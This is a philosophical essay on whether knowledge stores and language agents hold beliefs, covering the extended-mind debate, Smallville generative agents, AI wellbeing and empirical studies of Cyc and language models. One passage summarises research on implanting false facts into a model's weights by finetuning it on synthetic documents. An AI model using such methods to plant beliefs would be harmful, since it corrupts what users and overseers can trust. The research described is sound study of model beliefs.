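An organisation can adopt a store as its official position. If the shelter's manager approves every entry and the staff act on them, one could say that the shelter believes Fido is a dog. But the shelter would have that belief because of what the manager and staff do with the entries, and it could have it even if the curator had doubted every entry.

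The store's statements match the beliefs of individual curators even less well once an engine combines their entries. Suppose Maya enters a rule that every dog needs a licence, and Tom enters Dog(Fido). The engine derives that Fido needs a licence. But Maya thinks Fido is a wolf and so doesn't need one, and Tom thinks the council has abolished licences. The conclusion gets a definite content from what Maya and Tom meant by their words, yet both of them think it is false.

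## The view that the believer is the larger system that consults the store

Neither Maya nor Tom believes that Fido needs a licence, although the engine derived this from their entries. Suppose the shelter has an assistant, a language model that consults the store before it acts, and the assistant fills in the application and pays the fee. Anyone explaining the payment would probably say that the assistant thought Fido needed a licence. On the last of the six views, any beliefs belong to the whole system that uses the store, which plays roughly the part that memory plays in a person.

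### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument that a written record can be part of what someone believes. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

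Many people reply that until Otto looks up the address, he believes only that it is in his notebook. One could equally say that until Inga recalls the address, she believes only that it is in her memory, but nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing. Clark and Chalmers think it explains nothing about Otto either, since he uses his notebook as automatically as she uses her memory.

The same choice came up for the Fido system, which might have beliefs about dogs or only about its records. If the assistant pays the fee whenever the store lists a dog, beliefs about records seem unnecessary to explain what it does. But if it tells Ann that Fido is a dog according to an entry that is three years old and may be wrong, it is distinguishing the record from the animal, and attributing beliefs about records to it helps explain what it says.

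Clark and Chalmers also imagine Otto's twin, who is physically identical to him but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the difference between their beliefs lies in their notebooks. Software makes such cases common. Two shelters can run identical copies of a language model with different stores, one listing Fido as a dog and the other as a wolf. If the two assistants have standing beliefs about Fido, those beliefs differ only because the stores do.

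### Checking a curated store against the four conditions

Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's case that make it reasonable to count his notebook entries as beliefs. A knowledge graph such as Wikidata, which stores linked statements, may have some of these features when a language model consults it.

The first condition is constant use. Otto rarely acts on a matter that his notebook covers without consulting it. An assistant can fully meet this condition if its software searches the graph before every reply. Other assistants let the model decide whether to search, and the model may answer a question about Elvis Presley from its training without consulting his Wikidata item. An assistant that often skips the search in this way does not meet the condition.

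Otto can also find what he needs easily. A computer can search a large graph quickly, but it may search for the wrong thing. If Ann asks about the brown terrier in kennel 4 and the store contains only the name Fido, the assistant may find nothing. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman, Lucy, whose memory has an unusually poor connection to the rest of her brain. They say she still believes what she can retrieve, but they would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle to retrieve it and often failed.

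The third feature is automatic endorsement, meaning that Otto accepts what he reads without checking it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark says Otto should find the information about as trustworthy as a clear memory. Clark thinks mobile access to Google fails this test. Designers can tell a model to rely on whatever it retrieves, but whether it does so has to be tested.

They may also have good reason to make it cautious. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that notebooks exist in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so their users need safeguards that they don't need with their own memory. Clark replied that Otto feels no need to check his notebook, but accepted that if Otto became suspicious, it would stop being part of his mind. Oddly, this implies that an assistant that checks statements from Wikidata, which anyone can edit, against other sources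 has a weaker claim to believe them than a gullible assistant does.

Finally, each entry is in Otto's notebook because he consciously endorsed it in the past. A curated graph clearly fails this condition, because people wrote its statements, perhaps before the model existed, and the assistant had no part in accepting them. But Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that belief requires past endorsement, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. Clark's later list includes only the other three conditions.

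So the answer depends on the assistant's design and on whether the fourth condition is necessary. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions for most people, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. An assistant that searches one graph before every reply and repeats what it finds fits that description better than most people do.

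### Rupert's telephone directory

*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) argues that the fourth condition, past endorsement, creates a dilemma. Suppose Otto can always telephone directory assistance, does so whenever he needs a number, and trusts the operator. He then meets the first three conditions for every listed number, but it would be absurd to say that he already has beliefs about what all those numbers are. Requiring past endorsement prevents this result, but it gives a special role to what Otto has consciously accepted. This conflicts with the theory's aim of showing that the boundary between a person and their surroundings is not special.

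The dilemma is worse for a curated graph. If the fourth condition is required, the assistant believes nothing in the graph. Without that condition, an assistant that always consults and trusts Wikidata would have beliefs about every item in it as soon as an engineer connected the two, and would lose them all if somebody mistyped the database's address. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended cognition* calls this kind of problem "cognitive bloat".

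Rupert considers two ways to exclude the directory without requiring past endorsement. Clark suggested elsewhere that the resource must be tailored to its user, but a king could order his subjects to compile a directory just for him. The philosopher William Lycan suggested that the user must have caused the entries to exist. Rupert answers that somebody can create an enormous database by pressing a key, without understanding anything in it. An agent that runs a script to import a million records does much the same thing.

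One could accept that the assistant has all these beliefs, since people have many beliefs they have never considered, and we have no settled way of talking about assistants that would rule this out. But a person's unconsidered beliefs usually follow from things they already accept, and most of the directory doesn't follow from anything Otto accepts.

Rupert prefers the hypothesis of embedded cognition. On this view, thinking depends heavily on things outside the body but happens inside it. For example, someone who wants to speak to a friend doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room. If the friend is the only other living thing there, a quick look for movement is enough. The room makes the task easier without becoming part of the person's mind. Rupert compares this to history. Fully understanding Germany's invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy in the 1920s,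 but that economy wasn't part of the invasion.

On this view, the assistant's graph is a reference work. If the model believes that Fido is a dog, it does so only after the software has placed that sentence in its input. This is probably the best description of an assistant that occasionally looks something up in Wikidata. It is less convincing for a system that relies on its own records for weeks. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay the same from one conversation to the next, so nothing in the model may record Fido. Rupert could say that the assistant has no standing beliefs about Fido and forms a new one each time, but he would then have to say that a system pursuing the same plan for weeks repeatedly forgets everything the plan is based on.

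### Adams and Aizawa's objections

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that Clark confuses being connected to a thinker with being part of one. They joke that, by his reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The neurons that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle but aren't part of it. Similarly, Otto's frequent use of his notebook doesn't show that it is part of his memory.

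They think we need an account of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must be a certain kind of causal process and must involve content that nobody assigned to it by convention. As far as the evidence shows, they say, such processes occur in brains and don't extend into tools. Human memory has regularities, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items on a list best, but there is little reason to expect any interesting laws that also cover notebooks, photo albums and tattoos.

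For Clark, the important point is that the information in Otto's notebook, once retrieved, guides reasoning and action as a belief does. He denies that the notebook has to work like a brain. He also doesn't claim that it is a cognitive system by itself, and points out that a single neuron isn't one either. To answer the point about content, he imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages, which they can later read. The words on those pages have conventional meanings, but he thinks we would still count the pictures as part of the Martians' memory.

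The Martian example is persuasive only because we already assume that the Martians understand what they read. Adams and Aizawa require a cognitive process to involve some content of its own, but they don't require this of every part. Otto's brain can supply that content. In the assistant, the graph's content comes from its curators, so by Adams and Aizawa's standard the assistant can have beliefs only if the language model supplies some content of its own, however large the graph is.

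Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy. (This is Zed Adams; Aizawa's co-author is Fred Adams.) They add a different condition, that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its semantic activity. This might require the shelter's assistant to act on corrections. Suppose a vet shows it a test proving that Fido is a wolf. If it can only read the store, it may apologise and then tell the next visitor that Fido is a dog. It would come closer to taking responsibility for what it had said if it corrected the entry and withdrew the licence application.

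### How the generative agents remember

Clark and Chalmers started with Otto, who has plenty of beliefs without his notebook. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, make the bolder claim that some AI systems have beliefs and desires of their own. They have in mind language agents, which run a language model in a loop with stored text, observations and actions. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and his colleagues built in 2023, called generative agents. These live in Smallville, a simulated town, where they observe and act through descriptions in English. Each works as follows:

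1. A person writes a backstory for the agent, which describes its job, relationships and goals.
2. As the agent moves around, the program records its observations as English sentences in a file called the memory stream.
3. The stream soon becomes long, so the system selects from it. The language model scores memories for importance, and the system picks out those relevant to the agent's situation.
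4. The program asks the model to reflect, which means drawing general conclusions from the memories, for example about the agent's values and relationships. These conclusions go into the stream too.
5. Each day the program gives the model important memories from the day before, and the model writes a plan. The plan also enters the stream. It guides what the agent does, though the model can revise it if something unexpected happens.

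One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. On one theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. The agent's invitations fit this theory well. On a view like Dennett's, the agent counts as a believer because it would be hard to explain all those conversations without mentioning the party. On a view like Fodor's, it counts as one because its memories are sentences that have content and influence what it does, and they say its language of thought is English.

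They acknowledge that language agents may not fully count as believers on some theories. Some philosophers think that belief consists partly in dispositions to have conscious experiences. If language agents have no such experiences, they would be borderline believers at best on this view. Others define belief by details of human psychology that language agents may not share.

On their account, the best candidate for a belief that P is a sentence in the memory stream that says P. This leaves out much of what the language model learned in training. For example, an agent could presumably tell another resident that Paris is in France, even though nothing in its stream mentions Paris. If the agent believes this, some of its beliefs are not in the stream.

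The best candidate for a desire is a sentence saying that the agent desires something. Taken literally, such a sentence expresses a belief about oneself, which can be wrong. Someone may sincerely say that they want to learn the piano and never go near one. The sentence about wanting a party looks like a desire because the model reads it and plans a party. If the sentence had no effect on the model's plans, it would be a false statement about the agent.

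A hand-built store could fit into this loop. A person wrote the agent's backstory, and it affects the plans just as the agent's own observations do. If the program gave the model statements from the shelter's store in the same way, those statements would, by the same argument, be among the agent's beliefs. The rest of the loop would still have to make the plans and act on them.

### Doubts about the agents

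Bradley (2025) argues in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* that the behaviour and architecture of language agents, examined closely, cast doubt on the claim that these agents have the kinds of mental states that matter for wellbeing.

An agent's behaviour should be treated with caution as evidence, because language models learn from text that includes many stories about people planning parties. Asked to write a story about a café owner who wants to hold a party, a model might produce much the same invitations, and nobody would conclude that it wanted a party. Better evidence would come from situations that such stories don't cover, where the agent's behaviour would have to depend on its particular memories. One could also secretly change a single stored sentence, such as the one giving the date of the party, and see whether everything that should depend on it changed too.

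The architecture raises a different problem, which appears in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own discussion. They consider a novelist who gives her characters detailed beliefs and desires, then works out what each would do next. The characters seem to have everything that many theories require for belief. To exclude them, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a system has mental states of its own only if its behaviour can be explained without appeal to another being's thoughts about that behaviour. A marionette fails this condition, however complicated its movements, because explaining each movement requires appeal to the puppeteer's thoughts about it. They apply the condition to companies too. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer who has thoughts about what Microsoft is doing must file the papers, so on their account Microsoft doesn't literally have beliefs.

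The language model's role in Smallville looks rather like a novelist's, since it reads about a character and writes down what that character will do. If the model has thoughts about the character's actions, the agent may be its puppet. One reply is that the model is part of the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, and they doubt that a model alone has stable enough desires to be an agent. But the same model writes the plans of many residents, whereas a cortex normally belongs to one person. If the model has no thoughts, the agent isn't its puppet, but the agent's thoughts then have to arise from combining a model and a file that both lack them. That may be possible, since brains have thoughts even though single neurons don't.

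The puppet condition is less of a problem for curated stores. The curator who typed Dog(Fido) was thinking about a dog, and may not have known that the assistant existed. Her thoughts help to explain why the assistant buys a licence, but she wasn't thinking about the assistant buying one. It would be different if the manager entered a sentence to make the assistant tell visitors that the shelter was full.

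### Whether the sentences mean what they mean in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case depends on reading the agent's memories as ordinary English. A critic imagined a language agent whose software stores the opposite of each task it receives, then reverses it before use. If someone asks for a poem about existential risk, the software stores an instruction not to write one, and the agent writes it. Anyone who read the stored instruction as ordinary English would be wrong about what the agent would do.

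The two philosophers replied that the stored sentences needn't have exactly their English meanings, as long as somebody who knows the architecture can work out a translation. In this example, the translation turns each stored task into its negation, so "Do not write the poem" means that the agent plans to write it. Different agents may need different translations, but the philosophers think each agent's design determines one.

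This works for the reversed tasks because the software reverses all of them in the same way. The right translation is less clear when different parts of a system use a sentence differently. The delivery robot says that the bridge is open and drives as if it were closed. If its planner treated the sentence "The bridge is open" as a warning while its conversation program used it normally, no single translation would fit both. One could give a separate translation for each part, but then it would be unclear what the robot as a whole believed.

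Even the statements of ordinary agents in Smallville may need some translation. Suppose an agent records that there is coffee at the café. Smallville contains only data that the program treats as coffee, so the English sentence is literally false. But the agent's plans succeed whenever the simulated coffee is there, so it seems reasonable to translate "coffee" as "simulated coffee". Millikan's theory would give a similar translation, because it interprets statements by what must be true for the agent's actions to succeed.

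A recoverable translation helps people predict an agent and give it goals. It doesn't show that the agent has content of its own, since people can also translate a book. If people choose the translation because it makes sense of the agent's behaviour, they are ascribing beliefs in much the way McCarthy did, and the English in the file is only a helpful clue.

### Stores that agents write themselves

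A curated store fails the condition of past endorsement, but an agent's own notes may come closer to meeting it. An agent that observes Fido growling and records it resembles Otto writing in his notebook, since the system processed what happened and saved the result. It is therefore more plausible that the entry expresses the agent's view, although the loop may save observations automatically, without anything that resembles accepting them.

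Some designs from 2025 and 2026 separate the kinds of thing an agent stores, with one store for facts, another for its experience and a third for preferences. The shelter's assistant might have these three entries:

- **Fact:** Fido is a dog.
- **Experience:** On Tuesday, Fido growled at a visitor in a hat.
- **Preference:** Ann likes short answers.

The fact may have come from the curated store, in which case the assistant holds it on somebody else's authority, as people hold many of their beliefs. The second entry records something the assistant detected, so there is more reason to say it came from evidence. But the assistant's own notes aren't always more reliable. The language model may have misread the camera's report, or written that Fido growled when he only yawned. A later reflection that Fido dislikes hats would then rest on that mistake. Unless the system records which observations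 each reflection is based on, correcting Tuesday's entry will leave the conclusion about hats in place. Cyc's records of support were designed to prevent this kind of error, so in this respect a careful hand-built store can be more like a well-run mind than an assistant's carelessly kept notes are.

The preference in the third entry is Ann's, so storing it gives the assistant at most a belief about what she wants. The assistant may be disposed to please her, but that disposition comes from its training or its instructions. A store of preferences like Ann's therefore doesn't hold the agent's own desires, though designers could add a store that did. As with Wikidata's ranks, the label on each store matters only if the rest of the system treats entries differently depending on which store they are in.

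### Why it matters for moral status

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini care about these beliefs and desires because they think a system that has them may be able to fare well or badly, in which case people could harm it. They consider three kinds of theory about wellbeing. Hedonists say wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists say certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a person's life better however the person feels about them.

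On desire theories, a store has no wellbeing if it has no desires to be satisfied or frustrated. Cyc contains statements about what people want or dread, but these don't give it desires of its own. The party planner has a better claim to wellbeing, if its goal is really a desire. Chris Heathwood, who defends a desire theory, counts only the things a person is genuinely attracted to, and leaves out those they are merely disposed to pursue, as in a compulsion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses that action by reasoning from its basic goals. This standard is easy to meet, because a chess program also chooses its moves by calculating how to win.

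Hedonism may not exclude all these systems, because some hedonists explain pleasure as an experience that one wants to have. On this account, an agent with desires would also need experiences, or at least suitable representations, to feel pleasure.

If wellbeing depends on a list of goods that includes knowledge, a curated store looks most promising as a candidate for it. Cyc might seem to be doing very well if it knows even half of what its staff have entered. But philosophers usually hold that to know something, a subject must believe it and have come to believe it in a suitable way, and it must be true. Many add that the belief should be sensitive, meaning roughly that the subject wouldn't hold it if it were false, or safe, meaning roughly that it couldn't easily have been false. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an AI system's methods could be reliable enough to meet both conditions.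 If the shelter's staff check every animal and correct the store the same day, an assistant that relies on Dog(Fido) may meet them. The store alone can't, because it has no beliefs.

Suppose, though, that a store did count as knowing things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that anything that can have one of the goods that make up wellbeing is capable of wellbeing, with no further requirement. If knowledge is one of those goods, copying an encyclopedia into the store would make it better off, and deleting a volume would harm it. Most people will take this as a reason to doubt one of the premises. They could deny that the store knows anything, or say that knowledge benefits only a being that can already fare well or badly.

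One widely held further requirement is consciousness. Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, defends it against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, and notes that it has long guided debates about which animals matter morally. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had imagined a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and then begins to have a single unchanging one, of a plain white visual field. They find it hard to believe that this alone could turn its achievements and satisfied desires into benefits. Their example is effective against the claim that any experience at all is enough, but it doesn't rule out requiring experiences connected with the good in question, such as the experience of understanding what one knows. *The Value of Cognitive Experience* argues that the absence of conscious thought could drastically change someone's welfare, even though conscious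 thought isn't itself one of the goods.

Perfectionism, another version of the objective list view, says that a thing does well by developing the capacities that make it the kind of thing it is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves the instructions for each new item it learns to make, so that it can use them to make more complicated ones. One could similarly say that a knowledge base does well by becoming more accurate and complete. But a can opener also has a characteristic function, and sharpening it doesn't benefit it in the sense that matters morally. Perfectionists need a criterion that excludes can openers, and that criterion may also exclude knowledge bases.

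*Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of all three theories don't imply that current AI systems have wellbeing, and concludes that there is strong reason to doubt that they do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that doubt isn't enough to settle how to act. They imagine a video of what is probably a robotic dummy but has a 10% chance of being a person, and they think it would be wrong to press a button that tortures whoever is in the video to win ten dollars. They also think it would be reasonable to be at least 10% confident that some AI systems have wellbeing. Even readers who find that figure reasonable for an agent with goals have no similar reason to think a file of statements about dogs has a 10% chance of having wellbeing.

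If the believer is the larger system, deleting its store could still harm that system. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, and stealing Otto's notebook is a clear example. Wiping a Smallville agent's memory might be worse, since it would leave only a model that other residents also use. On a desire theory, wiping the shelter's store would harm the assistant only if the assistant wants something, and adding entries about Fido would not give it a desire.

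## Evidence on whether stored statements are used as true

Deleting stored statements would make little difference to a system that had never relied on them. Researchers can test whether a system relies on a statement as people rely on their beliefs by checking whether it revises the statement in response to evidence, combines it with others and acts on it. Few such tests of Cyc exist, and most are old. Tests of language models are newer and better controlled, but they mostly use ordinary text rather than statements from a hand-built knowledge base.

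### Pratt's visit to Cyc

In 1994, Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, went to see Cyc with a long list of questions. *CYC: Building HAL* (Stoffer, 2000), a student paper, quotes three of them. Given that Tom is 3 inches taller than Dick, who is 2 inches taller than Harry, Pratt wanted to ask how much taller Tom is than Harry, whether Tom can be taller than himself, and whether Tom can be shorter than Dick.

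He never got the chance, but the visit did reveal some of what was in the store. Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list message about Pratt's report, gives these examples:

| Cyc had | Cyc lacked |
|---|---|
| Bread is food. | Bread is not a drink. |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation. | Hunger and starvation are related. |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
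| The Earth has an atmosphere. | The sky is blue. |

The gap about bread is like the Fido system's inability to prove that Fido is not a cat. Cyc had no rule that foods are normally not drinks. One such rule would have covered every food in the knowledge base, although it would have to be a default that allows exceptions such as soup, which can count as both.

Most of these examples show that Cyc's staff hadn't entered certain statements, not that Cyc failed to use the ones they had entered. A child who doesn't know how big Jupiter is may still believe that bread is food. The example about hunger is more damaging, because Cyc had statements about hunger and starvation but nothing connecting the two. If a term's meaning depends even partly on its inferential links to other terms, Cyc's term for starvation meant much less than the English word does.

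Pratt's questions about height would have been a better test of whether Cyc used its stored statements. Nobody could have stored the answer about Tom in advance, so Cyc would have had to take in two new premises, add 3 and 2, and apply its stored statements about being taller. A correct answer would have shown that its general statements could be applied to a case their writers had never considered.

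Finney had the impression that most of Cyc's facts "just existed statically", connected only by mentioning the same concepts. If he was right, most of them did little of what beliefs do. But this was one reader's impression, seven years later, of a report on a brief visit. Stanford Magazine also reports that the session was short, and that Pratt thought Cyc's reasoning and knowledge were weaker than its promoters had claimed. According to Stoffer, Pratt ended his report by saying he had expected too much.

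### Tests on material that the teams had just entered

Cyc seems to have done better when its staff could prepare. A newspaper article that Finney quotes describes a Pentagon exercise in July 1998. Each team received 300 pages of data to enter into its system, and the systems then answered complicated questions about strategy. According to the company, which was the article's source for the result, Cyc scored higher than the dozen or so other systems combined.

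Finney found this consistent with Pratt's visit. Cyc was good at combining facts once somebody had entered them, and its staff had years of practice at entering them. The exercise was therefore some evidence that Cyc could combine its stored statements, but it didn't test common sense, because the relevant facts were in the 300 pages.

Project Halo, which the company Vulcan sponsored, had a similar design and published its results. *Project Halo* (Friedland, Allen and colleagues, 2004) describes a long-term plan for a "Digital Aristotle" that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge and solve new problems with it. In the pilot, teams from Cycorp, SRI International and the German company Ontoprise each encoded 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, a college-level course for American high-school students. Their systems then had to answer unseen questions and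 justify each answer in readable English. All three did about as well as the median human candidate. The Knowledge Systems Group at UT-Austin concluded on its *Project Halo* page that people can build such systems quickly with existing technology, and that the systems can do very well on hard new questions. The group had worked on SRI's system, so it was partly judging its own work.

The Halo questions tested whether the systems could combine stored statements, because no single entry answers a new chemistry problem. The justifications also show which statements a system used. However, a system could pass the exam without believing those statements, just as a student who thinks a theory is wrong can still work out what it implies and get full marks. The systems were also given no reason to doubt the syllabus and nothing to do except answer questions, so the pilot didn't test how they respond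 to evidence or whether they act on what they store. It also provides little evidence about Cyc's common-sense assertions, which were only a background to the chemistry that Cycorp's team added.

### Why nobody has settled the question about Cyc

The computer scientist Ernest Davis wanted outsiders to examine Cyc properly, but *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) gives several reasons why this is difficult. Unlike a translation program, Cyc has no particular task, so there is no obvious set of test problems. It is also hard for newcomers to use and harder still to inspect, so evaluators would need a lot of help from Cycorp.

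Precision, the proportion of statements that are true, is the easiest measure for most knowledge bases because an evaluator can download a few hundred statements and check them. Davis assumed that Cyc would have extremely high precision because people wrote its statements by hand. But he suspected that its writers might have used some symbols inconsistently, so that one assertion is true on one reading of a symbol and another only on a slightly different reading. Recall, the proportion of common sense that Cyc has, is more important, but nobody knows how to count all of common sense.

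Davis proposed checking, for each inference a person would find obvious, whether Cyc contains the knowledge needed to draw it. If it does and Cyc still doesn't draw the conclusion, the evaluators would determine whether the engine's methods were too weak, the computation took too long, or Cyc chose an invalid answer instead. If the knowledge is missing, they would ask how much work it would take to add it without making other answers worse.

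This procedure would separate two kinds of failure that Pratt's visit mixed together. Cyc may be unable to say whether bread is a drink because nobody entered the rule, in which case its other statements may still be beliefs. But if Cyc has the rule and never applies it, the rule is probably not a belief. A failure caused only by lack of time is less serious, since people in a hurry also miss consequences of what they believe.

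Davis also asked Cycorp to publish examples Cyc could handle, with variants to show why it didn't go wrong. He found the number of published examples "astonishingly small", and most of them only combined facts about classes with restrictions on what kinds of thing a relation applies to. Cycorp's customers had funded it for decades, which suggests they were reasonably satisfied, but outsiders knew too little about what they used Cyc for to conclude anything from that.

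No outside group seems to have carried out Davis's evaluation. In *Obituary for Cyc*, a history based on archival research, Liu (2025) concludes that the project failed to produce the general intelligence Lenat had predicted, and reports that Cyc never took part in public benchmarks. A system could still have beliefs without general intelligence, as dogs presumably do. The lack of tests means only that the evidence for how Cyc uses its statements still comes mostly from its design and Cycorp's reports.

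### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

When a retrieved statement contradicts what a language model learned in training, the model's answer shows which of the two it relied on. In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested this with more than 1,200 questions in six subject areas, including drug dosages and sports records. They recorded each model's unaided answer, then gave it a document with the correct answer changed, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly.

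The models replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to accept the document's answer if it was wildly implausible, and more likely to accept it if they had low confidence in their own. Those models are now old, so the 60% figure may not hold for current ones.

People treat testimony in much the same way. Someone who vaguely remembers that a dog weighs 20 kg will probably accept a vet's record that says 24 kg, but not one that says 240 kg. The results are some evidence that models compare a retrieved statement with the information they already have, which is part of responding to evidence. They are also evidence that models don't automatically endorse what they retrieve, as Otto was supposed to do with his notebook, because the models sometimes rejected what they read.

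But a model that answers 24 kg could be repeating the record without treating it as true. Telling the difference would require a task in which the weight matters but nobody mentions the record, such as calculating a dose for the dog. The same test would work for statements from a curated graph, since they normally reach a language model as text too. The model might rely on such statements more if it were given their source, or less if it were given the information that anyone could edit them.

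### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Retrieval leaves a model's weights unchanged, so once the document is gone the model goes back to its old answer. Researchers can also try to put a false statement into the model more permanently. In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Believe It or Not*, and proposed three measures of how deeply a model believes the result:

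- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact in tasks where nobody mentions it, such as rough numerical estimates that depend on it several steps back?
- **Robustness.** Does it keep to the fact when somebody challenges it, or when it examines its own answer?
- **Internal representation.** Do the model's internal states treat the fact like things it learned in the ordinary way? The researchers tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

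Neither stating the fact in a prompt nor mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights directly, implanted it deeply. A third method trains the model on many documents, written by a language model, that take the fact for granted. Facts implanted this way often behaved like genuine knowledge on all three measures. But if the new fact contradicted something basic about the world, the model gave it up more easily, and probes could distinguish it from real knowledge.

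Generality is close to what Stich meant by inferential promiscuity, so this is among the most relevant evidence on whether an inserted statement combines freely with others. It is discouraging for hand-built stores, because a retrieved assertion reaches the model through its prompt, one of the methods that worked badly. However, the assistant at the shelter retrieves Dog(Fido) whenever it needs it, so the statement could guide its behaviour for years even if the model stops relying on it when someone argues with the model in a single conversation. Dog(Fido) also contradicts nothing the model learned in training, unlike a false claim about gravity.

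A good measure of robustness has to include both challenges that a believer should resist, such as a bare "Are you sure?", and evidence that should change its mind, such as a DNA test showing that Fido is not a dog. If a vet shows the assistant that test and it still insists that Fido is a dog, it has failed to respond to evidence. The probes matter most to people who think that a belief has to be a certain kind of internal state, and McCarthy wouldn't have needed them.

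### How accumulated text changes what a model says and does

A model's opinions can change without anyone implanting new ones. In another 2025 study, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Jiayi Geng and colleagues compared models' stated views before and after they held long conversations or read a lot of text. GPT-5's stated views shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's stated views on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts arguing for the opposite position.

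The researchers also gave the models tasks in which they had to choose between software tools, and each choice implied a view. For example, if a model had read arguments against keeping dogs in kennels, booking a foster home instead of a kennel would suggest that it agreed, without anyone asking for its view. These choices changed in broadly the same way as the models' stated views.

Most tests of stored statements look only at answers, but here text that a model had merely read or discussed also affected its actions. Guiding action is the part of the belief role that question-answering systems have most trouble meeting. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the change came entirely from the accumulated text. That fits the view that the believer is the larger system, including its stored text.

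It is less clear that the models were responding to reasons. It is reasonable for a person to change their mind after reading a good argument, but someone who agrees with whatever they read last hardly has a settled opinion. The size of the shift doesn't show which of these the models resemble. One test would be whether bad arguments of the same length move the models just as far as good ones. The topics were also mostly matters of opinion, and a model might be much steadier on matters of fact, such as whether a particular animal is a dog.

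### Storing several conclusions instead of one

A mistaken entry can also keep an agent from finding the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses an outside service, API X. The service times out several times, and the agent records "API X failed". Because of this entry, the agent stops using the service and never finds out that the problem was a temporary limit on requests. Replacing the entry with "API X is operational" doesn't help for long, because the next timeout will reverse the entry again.

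Their system, BeliefMem, keeps several possible conclusions with a number for each. When a new observation supports a conclusion, the system raises its number by a rule called noisy-OR:

new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

where p is the old number and Δ is the strength of the new evidence, both between 0 and 1. The result can't go above 0.99, so the system never records anything as certain.

Suppose "permanently down" has the number 0.5 and "temporarily limited" has 0.4, and another timeout supports both with a strength of 0.3. The first number rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 and the second to 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. If a later observation, such as a successful request, supports a rival conclusion instead, the system cuts the number for "permanently down" to 0.25. When the agent next considers using the service, it sees the conclusions with their numbers and can decide to try again.

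This gives stored statements some of the flexibility that a typed entry lacks. A person who thinks a shop has probably closed down may still walk past to check, and an agent that sees 0.65 has a similar reason to retry. However, the rule is crude in how it counts repeated evidence. Starting from 0.5, eleven timeouts of strength 0.3 raise the value to the 0.99 limit, even if all eleven happened in the same minute for the same reason. A sensible person would count them as roughly one piece of evidence.

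Liao and colleagues tested the system on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations of up to 35 sessions, and on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They report that it performed better on average than other kinds of agent memory on both. LoCoMo mainly tests whether an agent can find and combine what it has stored, while ALFWorld also tests whether the stored conclusions help it act. The LoCoMo tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model might treat a flat statement such as "API X failed" as uncertain even without seeing any numbers. Higher scores also show only that the whole system works better, since a system could achieve them by treating its entries as useful hints rather than as true.

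### Beliefs about what an agent hasn't seen

BeliefMem's numbers apply to conclusions supported by past observations. An agent may also need to keep track of what it hasn't checked. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, give the example of a car about to change lanes. A program may simulate several futures in which the lane is clear, but the car may still hit something in its blind spot. If the program could look up what information it had about the blind spot and found none, it would check before changing lanes.

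They tested this idea in three text games by adding a component that a language model can query. In ALFWorld, objects are in closed places such as cupboards and drawers. For each object, the component starts with an equal probability for every place where the game could have put it. If a mug could be in any of five places, each gets 0.2. If the agent opens one of them, a drawer, and finds no mug, the drawer drops to 0 and the other four rise to 0.25. Once the agent finds the mug, that place gets 1. At any point, the agent can query the component for a list of the places where the mug could still be, most likely first.

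The researchers wrote the list of possible states and the rules for updating them, and took the starting probabilities from the game's design. In that sense, the component is a small hand-built knowledge base that changes as the agent explores.

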